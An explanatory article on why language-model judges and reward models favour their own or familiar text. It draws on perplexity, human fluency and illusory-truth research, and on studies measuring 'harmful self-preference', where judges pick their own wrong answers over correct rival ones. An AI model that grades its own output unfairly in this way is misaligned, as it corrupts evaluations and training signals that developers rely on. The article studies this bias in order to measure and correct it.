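# Why AI evaluators prefer familiar text, and what this does to reward models

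## Judges, reward models and the explanations to tell apart

Companies that build chatbots and other language models now use language models to grade much of their output. Researchers call a model in this role a *judge*. It reads answers to a request and gives a verdict, which may be used to rank products or train the next model. Judges often favour text that they wrote themselves, or text like it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) gives an example in which someone asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, replied that as an AI it could not see the objects around the person, then named ten common blue things and asked for more context. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo just listed ten blue things, five of which were also in GPT-4's answer. Human raters preferred the direct list, but GPT-4, judging the answers without labels showing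 who wrote them, preferred its own.

Wataoka and colleagues describe both answers as "of high quality", and the request has no correct answer to check them against. GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judge, also chose its own list, but that doesn't look like a mistake because the human raters chose it too. GPT-4's verdict is suspect only because it differs from theirs, and that difference doesn't reveal the cause. The hedged list may have been easier for GPT-4 to predict, or it may have shown habits of phrasing that GPT-4 shares. GPT-4 may also have rated the disclaimer as good practice, which it would be for some users.

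### Probability and perplexity

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by picking from these candidates. It can also calculate the probability of an existing text by multiplying together the probabilities it assigns to each token, given the tokens before it.

That product shrinks with every added token, so it would make any long answer look improbable. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity, as in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

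perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, their surprises are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.693. The average is 0.924, and the perplexity is the exponential of that, about 2.52. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. If the middle token were an odd word with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would be about 7.4.

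Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same answer can be easy for one judge to predict and hard for another. It also depends on the request, because "blue jeans" is a more likely phrase after a question about blue items. It does not measure quality, since a sentence repeated ten times soon becomes very predictable. Wataoka and colleagues suspected that low perplexity causes self-preference, but they could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so the blue-items verdict remains unexplained.

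### Judging formats and the order of answers

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three ways for a judge to evaluate answers. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In direct assessment, it sees one answer and gives it a number on a scale. In rubric-based evaluation, it decides whether an answer meets a stated criterion, such as "every item on the list is blue", and the answer's score is based on the criteria it meets.

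Each format has drawbacks. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a study that much later work followed. Direct scores avoid this problem, but they can miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes. Researchers can also use the judge's token probabilities, which carry more information than its verdict alone. Wataoka and colleagues divided the probability that the judge gave to the token "A" by the sum of its probabilities for "A" and "B". A judge that gives 0.6 to "A" and 0.2 to "B" thus gives answer A a score of 0.75.

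Pairwise verdicts depend on which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed a judge both answers in each order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. Newer judges do better, though unevenly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, and was still 0.083 for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. Repeating the test in the same order would not reveal this bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer would give the same verdict every time.

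For the study of self-preference this is a practical matter. If the judge's own answer always came first, a leaning towards first place would pass for a leaning towards its own text. Experimenters therefore show each pair in both orders, but they combine the two verdicts differently:

- Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise call a tie.
- Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, let a clear verdict stand if the other order gave a tie, and call a tie when two clear verdicts conflict.
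- Wataoka and colleagues average the two scores.
- Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, discard pairs on which the verdict flips.

The choice affects what a study can detect. Order matters most when the two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Close pairs are also where a mild preference for familiar text is most likely to decide the outcome, and discarding every pair on which the judge flips removes many of them. It can also leave little to analyse. In the summarisation experiments in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4 reversed itself on 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 58% and Meta's Llama 2 on 89%. Scoring each answer alone against a rubric avoids the problem of order, but Pombal and colleagues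 found self-preference there too.

### From pairs to a reward model

A judge is a general-purpose language model that follows a grading prompt. A *reward model* has grading as its only job. Developers collect pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected, and they train a model to give every answer a numerical score, r, that fits those choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

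P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every answer would change nothing. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer actually chosen. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2. In the second case, training strongly raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

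The formula does not account for why labellers choose an answer. Suppose that two answers are equally good, but labellers pick the more familiar one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will score the familiar answer 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40), which is correct by the standard of its training. Developers then use the scores to train another model, the *policy*, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

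AI can enter this process at three points. A language model may act as *judge* and supply the training score directly, which Pombal and colleagues note is increasingly common with rubrics. It may act as *labeller*, marking the chosen and rejected answers from which a reward model learns. And it nearly always serves as the reward model's *base model*. Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model and adding a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The rest of the network keeps what it learned from predicting text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models with different base models kept different leanings even when their preference data were identical. A developer who pays only human labellers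 therefore avoids AI judges and AI labellers, but not the influence of the base model. The *grader* is whichever model supplies the score in training, whether a judge or a reward model.

### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Panickssery and colleagues say a model shows self-preference when it favours its own output over text from people or other models, and self-recognition when it can tell its own output from theirs. They use "self" only to mean that the same model wrote and graded the text, and they don't claim that the model has any notion of itself. Under these definitions, a judge can prefer its own text without recognising it.

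A strong model that grades its own answers against a weak model's should usually prefer its own, so a high rate of self-preference doesn't by itself show bias. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, where they counted how often judges put their own answers first. Zheng and colleagues faced it too. They found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but the judges also favoured some other models. They concluded that they could not tell whether the judges were biased toward their own answers.

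Chen and colleagues drew the distinction that later studies use. Self-preference is *legitimate* when the judge's own answer is objectively better and *harmful* when it is worse. Suppose a judge solved an equation as 12, its rival got 15, and the judge votes for 12. The vote is legitimate if the answer key gives 12 and harmful if it gives 15. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use the terms "recognized merit" and "unearned credit". Summaries, conversation and blue items have no answer key, so studies usually substitute a human vote or a panel of other models, which have preferences of their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a November 2026 study of medical answers, found that judges ranked their own answers higher than other judges did. It includes no comparison with physicians, so some of those answers may have been clinically better.

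### The explanations and what each predicts

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, write that the sources of self-preference "remain contested". Wataoka and colleagues proposed low perplexity, in which the judge rewards text because it is easy to predict, whether or not the judge wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues proposed self-recognition, in which the judge must detect some mark of authorship, most plausibly style. A judge could also like a familiar style without recognizing the text as its own. Its own text may also be better, in which case preferring it requires no bias. Mahbub and Feng added that a judge may favor text that agrees with its own beliefs, meaning the answers it gives when asked the same questions.

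All of these explanations fit the verdict on a single pair, such as the two blue lists. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing one property and holding the others constant.

| Explanation | What the experimenter changes | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity | How predictable the text is to the judge | Scores rise as perplexity falls, whoever the author is; at equal perplexity the judge's own text has no advantage |
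| Familiar style | Wording and layout typical of the judge | Scores rise with the resemblance, even at equal perplexity |
| Self-recognition | The judge's ability to identify its text, or a label that names the author | The preference grows with that ability and follows a label even when the label is false |
| Real quality | Correctness or usefulness | Independent graders agree with the judge; between equally good answers the preference disappears |
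| Agreement with beliefs | The conclusion, in the same style | The judge favours the conclusion it would have reached, including another model's wrong answer |

A judge may also choose its own wrong answers through plain error. Roytburg and colleagues point out that a judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to grade it, and so may choose its own answer more or less at random. In that case, it should choose other models' wrong answers just as often. If the judge instead prefers answers that agree with its beliefs, it should favour only those wrong answers that match its own.

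In practice these properties are correlated, mainly because of how language models write. A model mostly chooses tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its output tends to have low perplexity when the same model scores it. Its style consists largely of habitual choices, so a stock opening such as "As a language model AI" is both a feature of its style and a series of likely tokens. Its beliefs appear as conclusions to which it assigns high probability. Training on good answers makes similar answers more probable, so quality is also linked to low perplexity. Recognition may even depend on perplexity, since Mahbub and Feng note that some detectors of machine-written text rely on how much a text's perplexity changes after small edits. Some of the explanations may therefore describe the same process at different levels, and proof that judges favour low-perplexity text would not by itself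 rule out style as an explanation.

Changing one property of a text tends to change the others. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave up on a controlled test because they saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Mahbub and Feng later tested style against belief using multiple-choice questions. They paired the judge's chosen option with a justification written by a competing model, and the competitor's option with a justification written by the judge. The judge then had to choose between its own answer and its own style. The test did not control for perplexity, because a justification the judge had written for an option it had rejected could be either easy or hard for it to predict.

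## Why people prefer text that is easy to process

Psychologists studying human readers have had a similar difficulty separating causes. A statement that someone has read before is easier to take in and feels familiar, and it is often true as well, because people mostly repeat what they believe. Many psychologists think that *processing fluency*, the ease with which a person takes in a stimulus, itself sways opinion. Schwarz (2020) distinguishes perceptual fluency, which depends on such things as how long a word stays on a screen, from the ease of working out what the word means. To show that ease affects judgement, researchers had to vary it separately from everything else, and their results are less uniform than the idea's popularity suggests.

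### Repeated exposure and liking

Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the classic demonstration, began with word counts. In a standard count of printed English, "happiness" appeared 761 times and "unhappiness" 49 times. Zajonc gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In 82% of the pairs, most students chose the more common word. Reward model scores show a similar pattern. But word counts can't show whether frequency leads to liking or liking leads to frequency. Zajonc pointed out that growers may plant many roses because people like them, or people may like roses because there are so many.

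He therefore controlled exposure himself. Seventy-two people took part in what they thought was a study of pronouncing foreign words. Each person saw and pronounced ten of 12 invented seven-letter "Turkish" words, two at each of five frequencies (1, 2, 5, 10 and 25 times), for about two seconds at a time. Zajonc then told them that all 12 words were Turkish adjectives meaning something good or bad, and asked them to guess how good on a scale from 0 to 6. Each word was assigned equally often to every frequency, including zero, so the result couldn't come from some words sounding more pleasant than others. All 12 words received higher ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less. By chance, that would happen about once in 4,000 experiments.

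Practice might also have made the frequent words easier to say. When Zajonc asked another 22 students how easy the words were to pronounce, their answers correlated at 0.46 with the words' average goodness ratings. He then repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters, which participants looked at without pronouncing. Exposure raised the ratings of all but one character. Ease of pronunciation therefore couldn't be the whole explanation, although Zajonc conceded that repetition might still have made the characters easier to recognise.

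Across the studies published by the late 1980s, the average correlation between exposure and liking was about 0.26, so exposure accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in liking. In pooled data from 81 articles, liking rose with exposure at first, then levelled off and fell.

### Repeated exposure and belief

Grading an answer usually involves deciding whether it is right, so research on what makes people believe a statement is relevant to AI evaluators. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate their confidence that each of 60 statements was true. The statements covered topics such as politics, sport and the arts, and all sounded plausible, but few students were likely to know whether they were correct. The students gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart. Their confidence rose for statements repeated in every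 session, whether true or false, and stayed the same for statements that were not repeated.

Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of its size, combining 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign that journals may have published studies that found the effect and left out those that didn't. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at g = 0.37, meaning that people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated statement is rated truer than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time. Even in experiments that showed statements up to 27 times, the largest increase in perceived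 truth came with the second encounter.

The average conceals large differences between conditions, especially in what people did when they first saw the statements:

| Condition in the studies that Ye and colleagues combined | Effect of repetition (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People first read the statements passively | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| People first did an unrelated task with them | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
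| People first judged whether they were true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| The items were news headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| People first saw a cue that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

These figures come from separate groups of studies that also differed in other ways, but judging truth at the outset still reduced the effect when Ye and colleagues allowed for those differences. The effect persists in people who know the facts and in people paid to be accurate, though it becomes unreliable for extremely implausible claims. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (2025) collected 108,600 judgements over 33 days and found that the effect ranged from practically absent in some people to large in others, with no sign that repetition consistently lowered anyone's belief.

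Fluency is the dominant explanation, but the referential theory proposes that people judge a statement by whether the things it mentions connect coherently in memory, and that repetition strengthens those connections. Ye and colleagues treat the two accounts as compatible. Both can explain why paraphrases work at least as well as exact repetition. The effect size (g) was 0.63 for repeated meaning and 0.36 for repeated wording, though the difference was not statistically significant. Because repetition changes both memory and ease of processing, its effects alone can't establish that ease is responsible.

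### Making text easier without repeating it

To separate the effect of easy processing from that of repetition, experimenters have to make something easier to process without showing it more often. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments*, Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998) did this with pictures in three ways. They briefly showed a matching or non-matching image beforehand, raised or lowered the contrast between figure and background, and varied how long the picture stayed visible. In each experiment, people gave more favourable ratings in the easier condition, which repetition can't explain.

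Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, applied the same idea to belief. According to the abstract, 229 undergraduates judged the truth of 32 statements that placed a city in a country, such as "Osorno is in Chile". The statements appeared on a white background in colours that were either highly visible (red and blue) or moderately visible (green, yellow and light blue). Participants called the moderately visible statements true at about the rate expected from guessing, and the highly visible ones true significantly more often. The colour of the type has no bearing on whether Osorno is in Chile, so ease of reading alone seems to explain the difference.

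The effect of colour was small, though, at about 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly a third of the size of the repetition effect. A change of colour may be a weak way to make statements feel easier to process. A referee in the *Peer Review File (2026)* for Ye and colleagues' paper warned against concluding that ease of understanding matters more than ease of seeing, because nobody had matched the two manipulations for how much easier they made the statements feel.

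The colour effect may also be less reliable than it seemed. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies to check an earlier finding that a sudden switch from low to high contrast makes a statement seem truer. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but neither the contrast nor the switch affected how true people judged the statements to be. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked weaker than researchers had thought.

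Some psychologists made the related claim that hard-to-read type makes people reason more carefully. Early results with puzzles supported them, but later studies failed to reproduce the benefit. Repetition has a well-established effect on belief, but the evidence that ease of reading produces that effect is weaker. Any explanation of an AI judge's behaviour that relies on this theory has the same weakness.

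### The fluency heuristic

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a stimulus, and it can influence liking, belief or confidence. The fluency heuristic, which Schooler and Hertwig published in 2005, is narrower. It is a rule for choosing between two options. If someone has to say which of two American cities is larger and recognises both names, the rule is to pick the one that comes to mind faster. If the person recognises only one, they should pick that one under a different rule, the recognition heuristic.

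The rule can work because ease of recall indirectly reflects facts about the world. Schooler and Hertwig built the rule into ACT-R, a computer model of human memory in which every record has a level of activation. Activation is higher for items a person has encountered more often or more recently, and more active records come to mind faster. Newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones, so readers see the names of large cities more often and recall them faster. A person can therefore use recall speed to judge which of two cities is larger without knowing either population.

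Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, tested this reasoning on people. They timed 160 students as they decided whether they had heard of various names. The names included 118 US cities, 100 German companies, 106 music artists, 50 athletes and 100 billionaires. For each group the researchers compared recognition times with a real quantity, such as population, revenue or wealth, and with how often the names appeared in a large archive of German print media. They defined the validity of fluency as

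v = R / (R + W)

Here R is the number of pairs in which the faster-recognised item has the higher value, and W is the number in which it has the lower value. If the faster-recognised name belongs to the larger city in 65 out of 100 pairs, v is 0.65, and someone who always follows the rule will be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recognition time is a rough measure because it also includes the time needed to read the name and press a key.

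Across four experiments, Hertwig and colleagues found that retrieval speed can indicate real quantities and that people can tell which of two names came to mind faster. People's choices, especially quick ones, also tended to agree with the heuristic, and they followed fluency when the experimenters manipulated it. These results are good evidence that the heuristic is often sensible, but how well it works depends on the setting. A name may come to mind quickly because it was in yesterday's news, or because it belongs to something famous for reasons unrelated to the question. In 2008, Hertwig and colleagues knew of hardly any systematic research on how well ease of retrieval tracks the truth outside the laboratory.

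Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013) argue more broadly that relying on fluency can promote valid judgements, and they ask whether people would have come to rely on it so often if it generally misled them. But they assume that ease is usually a valid source of information, which is the point that most needs evidence. Ease has a good record in judgements of city size, but whether it helps in grading essays or answers to medical questions depends on how ease is linked to quality in those texts.

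### When people stop relying on ease

If people treat ease as evidence, they should rely on it less when they can see that it comes from an irrelevant source, an adjustment psychologists call discounting. For example, someone who notices that a statement seems clear only because it is in bold type has no reason to find it more believable. The referee in the *Peer Review File* explained that ease loses its value as information once someone attributes it, rightly or wrongly, to an incidental cause. When the ease comes from repetition, people are more likely to notice the cause if they first saw the statement recently. The usual error is therefore mistaking the source of the ease, and using ease as evidence is not necessarily a mistake.

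Studies disagree on whether warnings reduce the illusory truth effect, so it isn't safe to assume that telling people about a bias removes it. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) found that warning people to expect false statements reduced the effect if the warning came when they first read the statements, but did little if it came just before the final test. When Ye and colleagues combined the literature, they found no reliable benefit from warnings at either stage. They suggest that many participants were already judging truth at first exposure, which may work like a warning.

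People can also learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. In one experiment in Unkelbach's *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), a learning phase altered the usual link between ease and truth, and participants then took ease as a sign of falsehood. Another experiment taught participants that highly legible statements tended to be false, then tested them on statements that were easy to process because they had seen them before. The reversal carried over to these familiar statements. This is strong evidence that people use ease as a learned cue, because a fixed attraction to familiar statements would have survived the training.

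### From human ease to perplexity

Reading times link perplexity to the ease of processing that psychologists study. Psycholinguists call the surprise of a token its *surprisal*. They measure how long people spend on each word by tracking their eyes or having them press a key to reveal the next word. People spend longer on words with higher surprisal under a language model, and the extra time is roughly proportional to the surprisal. Perplexity rises with average surprisal, so people should, on average, read low-perplexity text faster.

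However, a model's surprisal is only loosely linked to how easily people read a text. Very large language models can predict rare names and phrases that slow people down, and their surprisals often match human reading times less closely than those of smaller models. A powerful AI judge may therefore easily process a text that people find hard to read. Aktepe and Heck's studies also showed that people can read something faster without finding it more convincing, so a measure that predicts reading time may not predict judgement.

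More importantly, an AI judge may have nothing like a person's experience of ease. A standard language model does the same amount of computation on every token it reads, so it doesn't slow down over surprising words. A judge that writes out its reasoning can write more about a difficult answer, but only after reading it. Researchers calculate perplexity from outside the model, and they can do so even when the judge's verdicts don't depend on token probabilities.

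An AI judge could still have some access to how easy a text is to process. At each token the network predicts the next one, and its later computations could in principle compare that prediction with the token that followed. Experiments would have to show whether a particular judge does this and whether the comparison affects its scores. A correlation between low perplexity and high scores isn't enough, because it could come from real quality or from training on the choices of human labellers who favour typical text. In the second case, the judge would have learned to reproduce a human preference without the process that produces it in people.

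Going by the experiments on people, a judge uses a fluency heuristic only if it has an internal signal of which answer was easier to predict and that signal affects its verdict. Researchers could look for the signal by training a simple classifier to predict the difference in perplexity between two answers from the judge's internal state. A successful classifier would show only that the information is there, so they would then have to change the signal while leaving the text alone and see whether the verdict changes. If the judge uses the heuristic, it should favour whichever of two equally good answers the signal marks as easier.

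A judge might prefer lower-perplexity answers whether or not this helps it pick correct ones. Researchers can test whether it helps by applying Hertwig and colleagues' formula to questions with an answer key. R would be the number of pairs in which only the lower-perplexity answer is correct, and W the number in which only the higher-perplexity answer is correct. A value of 0.7 would mean the preference is a useful guide for that judge on those questions, and a value near 0.5 would mean it is no better than chance.

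Unkelbach's design offers the most demanding test. Researchers could give a judge graded examples in which the easier answer is always wrong, then test it on new pairs in which one answer is easy for a different reason, such as having already appeared in an unrelated part of the prompt. A judge that treats ease as evidence should now score the easy answer lower. If it still favours that answer, a fixed preference for familiar text is the more likely explanation. If a judge failed to discount ease after a simple warning, that would be weaker evidence of a fixed preference, because people often fail at that too.

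## Counting self-preference when the right answer is known

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer over a rival's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* gives this raw rate for eight recent models. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, compared with 18.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B.

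These numbers reflect the quality of each judge's answers as well as any bias, so they can't show on their own that Opus is extremely biased and Qwen is unbiased. The eight judges as a group also ranked Opus's answers best and Qwen's worst. Qwen seldom put its own answers ahead because they were weak, but it still placed them an average of 0.32 positions higher than the other seven judges did.

The raw rate at which a judge chooses its own answers also depends on which model wrote the alternatives. When Chen and colleagues had the older Qwen2.5-72B compare solutions to maths problems, it chose its own 86.4% of the time against the small model Mistral-7B and 15.8% of the time against GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024. To find bias, researchers need a separate assessment of the same answers, from people, an answer key or other models.

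### GPT-4 against human voters

Wataoka and colleagues used people. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They borrowed their measure from research on fairness in classifiers, where a common test is whether, say, a lending model identifies reliable borrowers equally often in two ethnic groups. The share it identifies is its recall. Here the two groups are the pairs in which people preferred the judge's own answer and the pairs in which they preferred the rival's:

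bias = P(judge picks own | people preferred own) − P(judge picks rival | people preferred rival)

A judge that follows people equally well in both groups scores 0. One that always agrees with votes for its own answer and never with votes for a rival scores 1. The counts for GPT-4 were:

| | GPT-4 picked itself | GPT-4 picked the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4 | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
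| People preferred the rival | 160 | 118 | 278 |

GPT-4's bias is therefore 1,852/1,960 − 118/278, or 0.945 − 0.424, which is about 0.52, the highest of the eight judges tested. Three of the others had negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 88%. GPT-4 preferred its own answer in 2,012, or 90%. So although its measured bias was 0.52, GPT-4 chose its own answer only 2.3 percentage points more often than people chose it.

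The two figures differ so much because the second row of the table is small. GPT-4 disagreed with people on 268 pairs, 160 times in its own favour and 108 times against. If those disagreements had split evenly, 134 each way, GPT-4 would have picked itself as often as people did. Its recall would have been 0.93 in the first row and 0.52 in the second, so its measured bias would still have been 0.41. This is because the same number of disagreements is a much larger share of 278 pairs than of 1,960. Most of the 0.52 therefore comes from ordinary disagreement combined with GPT-4 usually having the better answer.

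Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 160 to 108 less than once in 500 tries, but voters' mistakes could produce it even if the judge didn't favour its own answers. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs in which the judge's own answer is better 900 times, the judge never errs, and voters pick the wrong answer 10% of the time. People would vote for the judge's answer in 820 pairs (810 rightly and 10 wrongly) and for the rival's in 180 (90 rightly and 90 wrongly). The judge would agree with 810 of the 820 votes for its own answer but with only 90 of the 180 votes for the rival's. It would therefore have a bias of 0.49, and 90 of its 100 disagreements with people would be in its own favour.

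Real votes are noisy enough for this to matter. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, pairs of expert raters who both named a winner agreed 81% of the time. The counts are consistent with GPT-4 favouring itself, but also with it judging slightly more carefully than the website's visitors.

### Judges against an answer key

Chen and colleagues chose tasks whose answers a computer can check, so they didn't need voters. They used 500 maths problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the programming tasks in MBPP+, which runs each program on test cases. The 11 judges came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o.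 Using the same opponents ensured that no judge looked more self-preferring because its opponents were weaker.

Their main measures use only *decidable* pairs, in which exactly one of the two answers is correct:

legitimate share = (judge picks its own correct answer) / (judge picks its own answer)

harmful rate = (judge picks its own wrong answer) / (judge's own answer is wrong)

Chen and colleagues calculated each measure separately for every opponent and then averaged the seven results.

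Models that solved a larger share of tasks also judged a larger share of decidable pairs correctly, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for MMLU and 0.90 for programming. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the more problems a model solves, the more often its own answer is the correct one in a decidable pair. Even a judge that always picked its own answer would therefore appear more accurate if it were better at the task. Having the judges grade only other models' answers would remove this effect.

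The results for Qwen2.5-72B on maths look contradictory. About 97% of its votes for itself were legitimate (96.57% in the text of the study, 97.3% in its full results). Yet when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time. Some invented counts show how both can be true:

| Invented counts | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the rival's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
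| Own answer right, rival's wrong | 1,400 | 50 | 1,450 |
| Own answer wrong, rival's right | 43 | 7 | 50 |
| Total | 1,443 | 57 | 1,500 |

In the first column, 1,400 of the judge's 1,443 votes for itself were right, a legitimate share of 97%. In the second row, the judge chose its own wrong answer in 43 of 50 cases, a harmful rate of 86%. This high rate adds few bad votes to the total because the model is seldom wrong when its rival is right.

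A high legitimate share is therefore weak evidence of fairness. If the invented judge had picked itself in all 1,500 pairs without reading them, 96.7% of its votes would still have been legitimate. The harmful rate is more informative, and it can differ widely between judges with similar legitimate shares. On maths, Llama-3.3-70B had a legitimate share of 96.6%, almost the same as Qwen's, but a harmful rate of only 34%. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates. The trend was clear on maths and MMLU but weaker on programming, and this Llama model was an exception to it on maths.

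Qwen's 86% is also based on little data. It is the average of seven rates. Five are exactly 100%, and the other two are 53% (against GPT-4o) and 50% (against Mistral-Small). Chen and colleagues give no counts, but Qwen correctly judged 98.8% of its decidable pairs with Mistral-7B. There were at most 500 such pairs, so the 100% for that opponent comes from six cases or fewer. The average weights every opponent equally, however few cases it has.

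On MMLU, Qwen's harmful rate was 73.5%, ranging from 21% against GPT-4o to 100% against the smallest Llama. Some of the votes counted as harmful may be plain errors on hard questions, which Roytburg and colleagues set out to control for. These judges also gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and reasoning would have lowered most of their harmful rates.

### How each yardstick can mislead

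An answer key is the most reliable standard, but it covers only correctness. For maths and MMLU, Chen and colleagues asked their judges to assess the "quality" of the answers and did not mention correctness. They had also told the models answering MMLU questions to guess when unsure. A tiny model's correct answer may therefore have been a lucky guess with poor reasoning, and a judge that preferred a careful but wrong answer could have been following its instructions. This might help explain the 100% rate against the smallest Llama. It can't be the full explanation, because the programming prompt did ask which program was more accurate, and Qwen's harmful rate there was still 63%.

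An answer key also can't show which of two correct answers is better, so using only pairs with one right and one wrong answer leaves out many of the close comparisons in which familiar phrasing matters most.

Human ratings can cover any kind of text, but a judge may simply be more generous than people are. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, allowed for this with a regression. In simplified form:

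judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (added only when the answer is the judge's own)

Here β is how strongly the judge's scores follow human scores, and γ is the judge's self-preference. If leniency is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, a judge will give 0.4 to another model's answer that people rate at 0.5, and 0.65 to an equally good answer of its own. The full model has another term for answers from models related to the judge. Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted it to 5,364 answers from nine models, each scored by three trained raters. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. These effects were small, but so were the differences between models, and the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the self-preference.

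This method still depends on the human scores. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly every answer gets a high mark. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noisy ratings can inflate γ. If the human scores miss part of a real difference in quality, the regression attributes that part to self-preference. The same error occurs if a judge likes long answers more than people do and also writes long answers.

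The third yardstick is a panel of other models, which costs much less than human raters. In *Beyond the Surface*, a separate team (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracted a panel's verdict from the judge's. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B. Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen 50.0%, which makes Qwen look slightly biased toward its own answers. But a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 gave Qwen 54.5%, which makes Qwen look slightly biased against them. When differences are this small, the direction of the measured bias depends on the yardstick. The panel agreed with people on 74 of 100 other pairs.

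Subtracting overall win rates can also hide harmful self-preference. The invented judge in the table above picked its own answer in 1,443 pairs and had the right answer in 1,450, so subtraction shows no self-preference, even though its harmful rate is 86%. This may be why *Beyond the Surface* found less bias in larger models, while Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong.

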